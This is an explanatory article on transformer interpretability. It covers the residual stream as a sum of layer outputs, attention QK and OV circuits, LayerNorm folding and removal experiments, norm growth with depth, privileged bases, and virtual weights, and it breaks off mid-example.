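# The residual stream as a communication channel between transformer layers, and the virtual weights it creates

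## What a transformer adds up: the background

The residual stream is the running sum of vectors that a transformer keeps at each position of the text it processes. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, consist of many layers. Each layer takes its input from the running sum and adds its output back to it, so an early layer can affect one dozens of layers later. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reconstruct a trained network's computations from its weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity. Because the stream is a sum, multiplying the output matrix of one layer by the input matrix of a later one gives "virtual weights", the paper's term for weights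 that connect the two layers directly.

### From tokens to a prediction

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model that Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) presented in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The embedding matrix stores a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, for each token in the vocabulary, and the model begins by looking up the vectors of its input tokens. The model's width, $d$, is the same at every layer. GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, has $d = 768$. Pythia-6.9B has $d = 4{,}096$. It belongs to a suite of open models for research on training and scale, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built and describe in *Pythia*.

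The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, usually 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each block contains an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which many authors call a "feedforward layer". The MLP layer works on each position separately, using the same weights at every position. Only attention moves information between positions, and in the decoder-only transformers that generate text, the computation at a position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. In the textbook's example, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", attention has to bring the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet" so that the model can predict "are" rather than "is" as the next word.

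After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at each position into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives a probability for every possible next token. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Biderman and colleagues gave the Pythia models separate matrices, partly because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability research easier.

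### The running sum

No layer in a block replaces the vector that reaches it. The layer computes an output, also of width $d$, and the model adds this output to what was there before. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the result for GPT-2 as an exact equation. In slightly different symbols, the stream at position $i$ on arrival at layer $\ell$ is

$$x_i = e(t_i) + p_i + \sum_{c \text{ before } \ell} \Delta_c(i),$$

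where $e(t_i)$ is the embedding of the token at that position, $p_i$ a vector that encodes the position itself, and $\Delta_c(i)$ the output that an earlier component $c$ added there. The Pythia models have no $p_i$, since they use rotary embeddings, a method that brings in position inside the attention calculation and leaves the stream alone.

GPT-2 small has 12 blocks with 12 attention heads each. Apart from constant bias vectors, its residual stream after the last block is therefore the sum of 158 vectors: two from the input, 144 from attention heads and 12 from MLP layers. This sum is exact because GPT-2 normalises only the copy of the stream that each layer takes as input, not the stream itself.

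The 158 terms add linearly, but later terms depend on earlier ones. Each component computes its output as a nonlinear function of the stream at its depth, so changing an early term generally changes many later ones.

The equation still holds if the layers are arranged differently. In Pythia, the attention and MLP layers of a block run in parallel on the same input, and the model adds both outputs to the residual stream. The sum has the same form, but a block's attention output can no longer reach its own MLP layer.

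### Directions, maps and subspaces

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, $r \cdot x = r_1x_1 + \dots + r_dx_d$. It is zero when the vectors are at right angles, and when $r$ has length one it gives the extent of $x$ in the direction of $r$. A matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns turns a vector of $n$ numbers into a vector of $m$ numbers, each of which is the dot product of the input with one row. Equivalently, the output is the sum of the matrix's columns, each multiplied by the matching entry of the input.

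Such a map is linear, which means that $M(x + y) = Mx + My$. Applying a matrix to the whole stream gives the same result as applying it to every term and adding up afterwards. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, a set of course notes, use this on the unembedding matrix $W_U$. They move it inside the sum, and the logits become a sum too:

$$W_U x_i = W_U\, e(t_i) + W_U\, p_i + \sum_c W_U\, \Delta_c(i).$$

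Each attention head and MLP layer makes its own contribution to every token's logit, if we ignore the normalisation before the unembedding.

Multiplying two matrices gives the map that applies one and then the other. With vectors written as columns, $M_2M_1x$ applies $M_1$ first, so the later map is written on the left.

A subspace is a set of vectors that contains all sums and multiples of its members, such as a plane through the origin of ordinary space. The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the subspace that its outputs fill. A 768-by-768 matrix may have a rank of only 64, in which case its outputs fill a 64-dimensional subspace and it sends a 704-dimensional subspace of inputs to zero. Projecting a vector onto a subspace keeps the part that lies within the subspace and removes the part at right angles to it. Interpretability researchers often measure the size of a matrix by its Frobenius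 norm, $\|M\|_F$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The norm of the product of two matrices is never larger than the product of their norms.

### Attention heads as separate terms

An attention layer contains several heads, which do the same calculation with different weights. A head computes three short vectors from the stream at each position: a query $q_i = W_Qx_i$, a key $k_i = W_Kx_i$ and a value $v_i = W_Vx_i$. The length of these vectors is the head's width, which is 64 in GPT-2 small and 128 in Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 heads in each layer. To find how much position $i$ should take from position $j$, the head computes the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ and divides it by the square root of its width. Softmax turns these scores into weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and add up to one over all permitted positions $j$. The head's result at position $i$ is the weighted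 sum of the values, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}v_j$.

What comes next looks at first as if it mixed the heads together. In the original transformer, as Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) define it in *Attention Is All You Need*, the layer stacks the results of all heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix $W_O$. But the columns of that matrix fall into groups. The first group only ever multiplies numbers from the first head, the second group numbers from the second head, and so on. Cutting the matrix into one block per head, Elhage and colleagues obtain

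$$W_O\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ r^{2}\\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1} & W_O^{2} & \cdots \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ r^{2}\\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^{h}\, r^{h}.$$

In the original model, with its width of 512 and eight heads of width 64, this cuts a 512 × 512 matrix into eight blocks of 512 × 64, with no approximation. Programmers prefer the stacked form because one large multiplication runs faster than several small ones, but the sum is better for analysis because it gives each head its own term in the stream. Heads in the same layer cannot affect one another because they all take their input before any of them adds its output.

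Queries, keys and values are only intermediate steps, and substitution removes them. The score between two positions, before the division, is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Qx_i)^\top(W_Kx_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j,$$

and what the head adds to the stream at position $i$ is

$$\Delta_h(i) = W_O\sum_j A_{ij}W_Vx_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_OW_V\, x_j.$$

Two matrix products therefore describe the whole head. Elhage and colleagues call $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ the QK circuit and $W_{OV} = W_OW_V$ the OV circuit. The QK circuit takes two stream vectors and returns a number, and so determines which positions the head reads from. The OV circuit takes one stream vector and returns another, and so determines what the head copies from a position and in what form it adds this to the stream elsewhere. The two circuits are separable, so a head could keep its attention pattern but move entirely different information,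 or move the same information with a different attention pattern.

The attention weights $A_{ij}$ change with every text, while the two matrices are fixed after training. Softmax is also the only nonlinear step in a head. Elhage and colleagues therefore imagine running the model once, recording all attention patterns, and running it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, each head is a linear function of the stream.

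Both matrices are $d \times d$, but their rank cannot exceed the width of the head. In GPT-2 small, two factors with a total of 98,304 numbers determine all 589,824 entries of $W_{OV}$. Multiplying out the factors to run a model would waste a great deal of computation, but the products are useful for analyzing a head in terms of the residual stream.

Authors use different notation, so it is easy to transpose a matrix by mistake. Jurafsky and Martin write vectors as rows, so their matrices multiply from the right. Wang uses column vectors but stores the query, key and value matrices transposed, and writes $W_QW_K^\top$ for the same QK circuit.

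### A neuron's two directions

An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. A neuron is one of those intermediate numbers together with the weights on either side of it. Row $m$ of the first matrix is the neuron's read direction $r_m$, and column $m$ of the second is its write direction $w_m$. Biases aside, the layer's output is

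$$\Delta(i) = \sum_m g(r_m \cdot x_i)\, w_m.$$

Suppose the stream has three dimensions, and a neuron has the read direction $(1, -1, 0)$ and the write direction $(0, 0.5, 1)$. Let $g$ be ReLU, the function Vaswani and colleagues used, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the stream is $(3, 1, 5)$, its dot product with the read direction is 2, so the neuron adds $(0, 1, 2)$. If the stream is $(1, 3, 5)$, the dot product is −2, so the neuron adds nothing. The third entry of the stream doesn't affect this neuron, although the neuron can change that entry.

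Loftus and colleagues describe the input weights as pattern detectors, and the neuron's activation as the strength with which it adds its output vector to the stream. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, and the input affects only the size of that multiple and, with some functions $g$, its sign. MLP layers typically have four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer.

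With frozen attention patterns, one can multiply matrices straight through a head, from its input to its output. The function $g$ prevents this in a neuron, so any chain of matrix products has to stop at $g$ and start again after it.

### Where the running sum came from

The additive design began as a way to train deep networks. In *Highway Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015), each layer outputs a mixture $T(x)\,H(x) + (1 - T(x))\,x$, where $H$ is an ordinary layer and $T$ is a learned gate between zero and one. When the gate is near zero, the input passes through almost unchanged. The idea came from the LSTM, an older network for sequences that uses gates to control its memory.

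He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, dropped the gates and added the input back directly, $F(x) + x$. They had found that a plain image network with 34 layers reached a higher training error than one with 18, even though the deeper network could in principle have copied the shallower one and had its extra layers pass their input through unchanged. With the additions, the 34-layer network did better, with an error of 25.03% on the ImageNet test of image recognition, compared with 27.88% for the 18-layer network. A layer in such a network has to learn only the "residual", the difference between its input and the desired output.

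Their networks still applied a nonlinearity after each addition, so the total was not yet a pure sum. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) moved the nonlinearity into the branch and wrote out the resulting equation, in which any deep layer receives the input plus the sum of all preceding outputs. A plain network would have a long product of matrices instead. They also tested the effect of interfering with the path. In a 110-layer network, halving both the carried signal and each layer's output raised the error on small images from 6.61% to 12.35%.

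The 2017 transformer adopted the additions but normalised the total after each one, so the result was again not a pure sum. GPT-2 moved the normalisation to the input of each layer.

*Resnet in Resnet* (2016) already uses the phrase "residual stream", for a path with shortcuts in an image network that runs beside a "transient stream" without them. Transformer researchers mostly called the vectors "embeddings" until Elhage and colleagues argued against that name, because the vector at one position often holds information about other tokens. They claimed little novelty for their mathematics, noting that Dong and colleagues had derived the same expansion of an attention network into paths while studying what such networks can express. Elhage and colleagues saw their contribution as using this algebra to reverse engineer trained models. Fixed addition has remained the usual design, as Zhang (2026)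 observes in *Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures*, though some newer models learn how to combine the outputs of earlier layers.

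## In what sense the residual stream is a channel

Elhage and colleagues make four claims when they call the residual stream a communication channel: the stream does no processing itself, layers communicate only through it, they read from it and write to it linearly, and what a layer writes stays there until another layer cancels it. All four claims follow from the equations of GPT-2 or Pythia if one leaves out normalisation, but some of them are weaker than they seem.

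### A sum that keeps its terms

In "pre-norm" transformers such as GPT-2, the model changes the residual stream only by adding to it. The original "post-norm" design also normalised the stream itself, and each normalisation altered everything that earlier layers had written.

Addition also preserves what each component writes. If component $c$ adds a vector $\Delta_c$, that vector is a term of the sum at every later depth, and a later component can cancel it only by adding its negative, as some neurons and heads appear to do. But later components read the whole sum, so $\Delta_c$ can have less and less influence as other terms are added. This happens in most trained models because the norm of the residual stream grows with depth.

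### Up through the layers and across the text

At each position, the stream carries information from earlier layers to later ones, and attention heads carry it to later positions. In "The keys to the cabinet are", a component at "keys" can write to the stream that the word is plural. This information stays in the stream at "keys", and a head at "cabinet", perhaps several layers later, can attend to "keys" and add a version of it to the stream at "cabinet". Layers after that head can use this version to predict "are", but it is not available to earlier layers or at earlier positions.

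Suppose that component $c$ writes $\Delta_c(j)$ at position $j$, and that a later component has the read matrix $W$. At the same position the reader receives $W\Delta_c(j)$. At a later position $i$, by way of a head with attention weight $A_{ij}$, it receives

$$A_{ij}\,W\,W_{OV}\,\Delta_c(j).$$

In GPT-2 small, the residual stream carries 768 dimensions, the full width of the model, while a single head passes on at most 64. Elhage and colleagues note that one could treat the stream as an extra head that always attends to its own position and copies everything, with the identity matrix for both $A$ and $W_{OV}$. This would shorten their equations, but they kept the stream separate because it behaves differently from real heads.

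While a model processes a given text, its layers are connected only through the residual stream. When it generates text, each token it picks becomes the next input, so information can also pass from the last layer back to the first. This route is very narrow, because one choice from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens conveys less than 16 bits.

### How much a linear read gives

Each component starts with a matrix multiplication, so its input splits into contributions from earlier components. For a neuron with read direction $r$,

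$$r\cdot x = \sum_c r\cdot \Delta_c .$$

The neuron then applies its nonlinear function to the total, and after that the contributions no longer separate.

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, the Columbia computer scientist John Hewitt argues that people expect far more than this from a "linear" stream. Suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream at some layer in order to steer the model. One might expect the stream at a later layer to change by $v$ too. In fact it changes by

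$$v + \sum_c (\Delta'_c - \Delta_c),$$

where the sum covers all components in between. They now read a different stream and respond with different outputs $\Delta'_c$, and nothing in the architecture keeps these differences small or predictable. Hewitt adds that even a network without residual connections is linear in its layers' outputs in a trivial sense, if one gives the last output a weight of one and all earlier outputs a weight of zero.

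Those zeros matter, though, because in a plain network a neuron in layer 9 receives layer 2's output only after the layers in between have transformed it. In a residual network, it also receives that output directly, through a fixed matrix. Hewitt's argument refutes the idea that the architecture guarantees the results of steering, but virtual weights need only the linear step at each component's input. He also objects that writes are nonlinear, because his formula for an MLP layer ends with a normalisation. GPT-2 and Pythia have no such step, although some newer designs do.

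Since components are nonlinear, the combined effect of two messages on one reader need not equal the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is −1.5 and two earlier components can each raise it by 1. Either message alone leaves the neuron inactive, but both together activate it. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) treat the general case in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, representing a transformer as a graph with components as nodes and the possible pathways through the stream as edges. If two edges change a reader's input by small amounts $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$, the joint effect on a measure of the model's performance differs from the sum of the separate effects by approximately $\Delta m_1^\top Q\,\Delta m_2$, where $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of that measure with respect to the input. One therefore can't always rate a connection's importance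 in isolation.

### The rival picture: a prediction under revision

In 2020 a LessWrong writer known as nostalgebraist proposed a different way to look at the same sum, called the "logit lens". It applies the unembedding matrix to the stream at a middle layer, as if the model ended there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Doing this at every layer produces a series of guesses at the next token. On this view, the stream holds a draft prediction that each layer improves.

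The arithmetic of the two pictures is the same. Leaving out the final normalisation, the logits are

$$W_U x_{\text{final}} = W_U x_\ell + \sum_{c \text{ from } \ell \text{ on}} W_U \Delta_c ,$$

so the lens at layer $\ell$ gives the prediction the model would make if all remaining layers added nothing. Whether this is also the model's provisional answer is a separate question. A middle layer may write in directions that the unembedding hardly reads and that a later layer turns into a prediction. The plural of "keys" is there for the benefit of another position and need not show up in the guesses at all. As Hewitt points out, the lens would be valid by design only if the map from the middle of the network to its end were linear. Where it works, that is an empirical finding.

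The method remains in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, covers it alongside the tuned lens, which learns a separate transform for each layer, and the more recent Jacobian lens.

Elhage and colleagues saw that the logit lens exploits the same linear structure as their own method, but they wanted to understand the heads and neurons that contribute to the stream. They considered the stream itself less fundamental because it is only the sum of those contributions. It is also hard to interpret directly because so many neurons share it. With four neurons per dimension in each MLP layer, the lower half of a 50-layer transformer has 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and these neurons communicate through the stream with equally many above. Elhage and colleagues therefore preferred to multiply out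 the weights and examine each line of communication separately.

### Normalisation and the part that folds away

So far the reads have been linear only because the formulas left out a step. Before a layer multiplies the stream by its input matrix, it normalises it. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, give the two usual formulas. With vectors as columns, LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, is

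$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = D_\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu\mathbf{1}}{\sigma(x)}+\beta,\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_k x_k,\qquad \sigma(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_k (x_k-\mu)^2+\varepsilon}\,,$$

and RMSNorm is

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = D_\gamma\,\frac{x}{\rho(x)},\qquad \rho(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\|x\|^2+\varepsilon}\,.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones, $D_\gamma$ is a diagonal matrix that multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, $\beta$ is a learned bias, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, including the LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

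Most of LayerNorm is linear. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the fixed matrix $C = I-\frac1d\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, which removes one direction out of $d$ and leaves the others alone. If the layer's input matrix is $W$ and its bias $b$, then

$$W\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)+b = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,(W D_\gamma C)\,x + (W\beta+b).$$

"Folding" LayerNorm into a model means computing $WD_\gamma C$ and $W\beta+b$ once and storing them as the new weight matrix and bias. This does not change the model's output. For RMSNorm, the folded matrix is $WD_\gamma$.

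The remaining factor, $1/\sigma(x)$, is a single number for each position and layer, but it depends on the entire stream. Batch normalisation, an older method, uses fixed averages after training, so it could be folded completely into the weights. Elhage and colleagues say that a transformer built with it would match their theory exactly. With LayerNorm, they treat the scale as a variable weight on every path through the layer. Paths through different layers then have different factors, which makes their strengths hard to compare.

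### What freezing the scale assumes

Because of the shared factor, a component can affect a reader without writing in any direction the reader reads. Suppose the stream is $(2,-2,0,0)$ and a reader has the folded read direction $(1,-1,0,0)$. The dot product is 4 and $\sigma$ is 1.41, so the reader receives 2.83. If another component then adds $(0,0,4,-4)$, which is at right angles to the read direction, the dot product is still 4, but $\sigma$ rises to 3.16 and the reader receives 1.26.

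Researchers usually deal with this by freezing the scale. They run the model on a text, record $\sigma$ at every position and layer, and treat the recorded values as constants. The contributions of all components then add up exactly to what the reader received. This leads to an error only if one interprets a contribution as the difference the component made, because removing the component would also change $\sigma$.

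Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error at the last step, from the stream to the logits. With the recorded scale, the contribution of a head is $W_U\Delta_c/\sigma(x)$ (with folded weights). Its true direct effect is

$$\frac{W_Ux}{\sigma(x)}-\frac{W_U(x-\Delta_c)}{\sigma(x-\Delta_c)}.$$

They compared the frozen-scale estimate of each attention head's effect with the true effect of removing the head. The test used GPT-2 small and 1,000 passages of 512 tokens, and measured the logit of the correct next token. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the true effect. A frozen scale is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a head were absent, though it is safe for dividing the input a component received into separate contributions.

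"Freezing" can also mean replacing $\sigma$ with one constant for all tokens, which would make every read exactly linear. This breaks the trained model, even though $\sigma$ varies little from text to text except at the first position and the end-of-text token, where it is much larger. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, froze all the LayerNorms of GPT-2 small at once and could not repair the model. Its loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, normally about 3) either stayed far above 20 or became NaN (not a number).

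### Models that do without LayerNorm

Heimersheim succeeded in removing GPT-2's LayerNorms gradually. He replaced them one at a time with a version that had a constant scale, and trained the model briefly after each step so that it could adapt. He treated the inputs to queries and keys separately from the inputs to values, which were more sensitive, and gave the first position and the end-of-text token their own constant until late in the process. The procedure took about 500 million tokens of text and two hours on one graphics processor. The final model had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 2.966 for a GPT-2 that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorms. On The Pile, a more varied collection, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimated that shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters would raise the loss by about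 the same amount, 0.05.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They added a training penalty that pushes $\sigma$ towards the same value at all positions. Kanavalau and colleagues instead faded out all the LayerNorms together by mixing each one with a fixed linear map and slowly shifting the weight to the map. The losses on OpenWebText were as follows.

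| GPT-2 model | With LayerNorm, after extra training | Without, Baroni and colleagues | Without, Kanavalau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 |

The method also works on a variant of the architecture. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a model of GPT-2's scale that uses sparsemax instead of softmax in its attention layers. Replacing all 25 normalisations with fixed maps and folding them into the weights raised the loss by only 0.0087.

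In such a model the error of 49% falls to zero, because each read is an exactly linear function of the stream and a product of folded matrices describes a direct connection without any hidden factor. Heimersheim took his result as evidence that freezing the scale in ordinary models probably hides nothing important. But Baroni and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium does use LayerNorm, even though it can learn to work without it. A few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP layer write large vectors that change all logits about equally. Softmax ignores an equal change to all logits, so these neurons can affect the prediction only by altering the final $\sigma$, which makes the whole prediction more or less confident. Holding the three strongest at their average value raised the loss of the original model and had no effect on the LayerNorm-free version, which was also overconfident.

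Removing LayerNorm had other effects on the model. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first position normally grows to a length of about 3,600, close to ten times that of other positions. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between roughly 300 and 500. A LayerNorm-free model is therefore similar to the original but not identical, and findings about one need checking in the other.

Baroni and colleagues measured an average loss of 130 on The Pile for their largest model, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm, although its median loss was 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original. Nearly all of the average came from a handful of sequences on which the model was extremely overconfident. The fully norm-free XL model of Kanavalau and colleagues had a loss of 2.65 on the same collection, so a norm-free model of this size can avoid the failure.

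Kanavalau and colleagues explain why the final normalisation is the hardest to remove. With it in place, stretching the last stream vector leaves the logits unchanged, so longer vectors don't lower the loss. Without it, once the correct token is ahead, scaling up all the logits lowers the loss, so training keeps scaling them up without limit. To prevent this, they added a penalty that keeps the last vector near a fixed length. They also trained small models of 1 to 30 million parameters on children's stories, gradually removing the normalisations inside the blocks during training. The loss ended 0.7% to 1.5% higher than usual.

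These experiments used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Linear methods also face obstacles other than normalisation, which may not be the main one. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping an internal vector, treating the rest of the model as linear. Baroni and colleagues found that it was no more accurate on a version of GPT-2 small without LayerNorm, although many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for its errors.

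### A stream that gets longer with depth

The stream vector usually gets longer from layer to layer, which the formulas do not show but a fixed scale for each layer can account for. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Between layers 5 and 41, the vector's length increased by about 4.5% per layer. It grew nearly fivefold over those 36 layers, so a vector that a component writes at layer 5 is about a fifth as large relative to the stream by layer 41. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the mean length in LLaMA-3.2-1B rises from 9.26 to 941.86 over the depth of the model.

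Growth depends on how each update lies relative to what is already there:

$$\|x+\Delta\|^2=\|x\|^2+2\,x\cdot\Delta+\|\Delta\|^2 .$$

To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, a block's update must be about 30% as long as the stream if the two are at right angles, but only 4.5% as long if they point the same way. GPT-2 XL lies between these cases. Heimersheim and Turner calculated that unrelated vectors of the observed size would have produced far less growth than was observed, and perfectly aligned ones far more.

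*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives an argument for why later layers write longer vectors. The sum of $L$ independent unit vectors has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$, so a new layer has to write a vector of about that length to overwrite the total rather than change it slightly.

Heimersheim and Turner guess that the stream gets longer with depth because drowning out old information with slightly larger new vectors is easier than deleting it. To cancel a vector $v$, a component has to write exactly $-v$, but it reads only a normalised copy of the stream and has no direct access to the original scale. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes the same point, that layers can match the length of the stream only on average and so write too much at some tokens and too little at others. In support of their explanation,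 Heimersheim and Turner found that the OV matrices of GPT-2 XL grow with depth at about the same rate as the outputs of the attention layers, which means that training has built the growth into the weights. In some models from EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, the stream instead gets shorter over part of its depth, so those models can apparently cancel some of what they have written.

*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the entries of a pre-norm stream can grow at most exponentially with depth, given weight decay (a training penalty on large weights). This is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that the entries must grow. The outputs of later layers also don't always grow as fast as the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures the ratio of each layer's output to the length of the stream at that depth in Llama 3.1 70B.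 The ratio drops sharply near the middle, and most later layers change the stream much less, except for the last few.

A message stays in the residual stream's sum until something cancels it, but a component that reads the message receives it divided by $\sigma$, which grows with depth. Unless the component's weights compensate, a matrix product that ignores this scale will overstate connections between distant layers.

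### Rotating the stream changes nothing

If the stream is just a channel, its individual coordinates should have no meaning of their own. A short proof makes this precise. Let $R$ be a rotation, a matrix with $R^\top R=I$. Replace every write matrix $W_O$, including the embedding, with $RW_O$, every bias $b$ that a layer adds to the stream with $Rb$, and every read matrix $W_I$, including the unembedding, with $W_IR^\top$.

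The stream now starts as $Rx$ instead of $x$. The first reader computes

$$(W_IR^\top)(Rx)=W_Ix,$$

exactly what it computed before. Its internal numbers are unchanged, and it writes $R\Delta$ instead of $\Delta$. The new stream is $Rx+R\Delta=R(x+\Delta)$, again the old one rotated. The same step applies to each layer in turn, and at the end the unembedding cancels the rotation and returns the same logits.

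The proof also works with normalisation if we first adjust the weights. A rotation preserves length, so it doesn't change RMSNorm's scale, but the gains $D_\gamma$ act on individual coordinates, so we first fold them into the read matrices. For LayerNorm, we also subtract the mean from every vector the components write. This doesn't change what any component reads, because LayerNorm removes the mean anyway. The stream then has a mean of zero, so $\sigma$ depends only on its length.

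Infinitely many weight settings therefore describe the same model, each with different coordinates in the stream. Elhage and colleagues say that the stream has no "privileged basis". The neurons of an MLP layer do have one, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align meaningful properties with single neurons.

### Why trained models favour some coordinates anyway

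In real models, the coordinates of the residual stream don't look arbitrary. Tim Dettmers had reported that in large transformers a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) set out to explain this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280, they found 20 to 60 coordinates whose absolute value ever exceeded 6. In an arbitrary basis, a strong signal should spread across all the coordinates, with about $1/\sqrt{1280}$ of its length, or 3%, in each.

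Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, without requiring a threshold. If the residual stream has no preferred directions, the coordinates of a stream vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured values were far higher. Randomly rotating the same vectors brought the kurtosis to almost exactly 3.

Something in the model or its training had to break the symmetry, and the three researchers tested possible causes. LayerNorm treats coordinates separately through its mean and its gains, so they trained a model with a single gain and no mean subtraction. Its tails were as heavy as before, or heavier. Another possible cause was limited arithmetic precision, which might make it useful to keep large and small signals in different coordinates. They rotated a trained model as in the proof above, and the loss barely changed from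 about 3.02.

They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In one model, all layers shared one rotation. The stream had a kurtosis of 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates the layers computed in. In another, each read and write had its own rotation, and only small traces of the effect remained. Both models learned as well as a normal one. So transformers don't need favoured coordinates, but tend to develop them when all layers store their weights in the same coordinate system.

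This pointed to the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training. Adam, the usual choice, divides each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's past gradients, so rotating the weights before training and rotating them back afterwards would produce a different model. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whose steps are proportional to the gradient, the rotation would make no difference. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah had provisionally blamed Adam by process of elimination.

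Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus later ran the direct test in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum, which also treats all directions alike. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero throughout the SGD run, even though that run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the effect in a small model, but large language models aren't normally trained with SGD, and the test would be expensive to repeat at scale. Other optimisers that adapt their step sizes don't necessarily behave like Adam. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) proves that Shampoo and SOAP, which adapt to whole matrices rather than single weights, can treat rotated problems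 alike.

Pre-norm transformers also tolerate extreme values well in the forward pass. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) observes that each layer normalises its input, so the next computation depends much more on the stream's direction than on its length.

Favoured coordinates do not contradict the proof, which concerns what a model computes and not which of many equivalent weight settings training will find. They do affect anyone who inspects the stream one coordinate at a time, because a handful of coordinates can dominate any average or comparison. The product of a later read matrix and an earlier write matrix avoids this problem, since the rotation drops out:

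$$(W_IR^\top)(RW_O)=W_IW_O.$$

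## Virtual weights: connecting two layers by multiplying their matrices

The product $W_IW_O$ of a read matrix and an earlier write matrix is the matrix of virtual weights between two components. It follows in one step from the additive stream. Suppose an early component writes $\Delta = W_Oa$, where $a$ lists its internal numbers (for an MLP layer, the activations of its neurons). By the time a later component reads the stream, this vector is one term among many. If $s$ is the sum of all the others, the reader receives

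$$W_Ix = W_I(s + W_Oa) = W_Is + (W_IW_O)\,a .$$

The matrix $W_IW_O$ turns the early component's activations directly into inputs of the later one, as an ordinary weight matrix does between neighbouring layers of a plain network. Its entries are "virtual" because the model neither stores nor computes them.

The layers in between don't appear in the product because they only add to the stream. If together they add $F(x)$, the reader receives $W_I(x + F(x)) = W_Ix + W_IF(x)$, and the first term doesn't depend on $F$. The layers in between may well respond to the writer, but their response is part of $F(x)$ and reaches the reader indirectly.

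In models with normalisation, all of this holds only up to the factor $1/\sigma$, which depends on the text.

For a small example, take a stream with three dimensions and a neuron that writes $(2, 0, 1)$. Reader A, a later neuron with the read direction $(1, 1, -1)$, receives $2 + 0 - 1 = 1$. Reader B has the read direction $(1, 0, -2)$ and receives $2 + 0 - 2 = 0$. As a matrix product,

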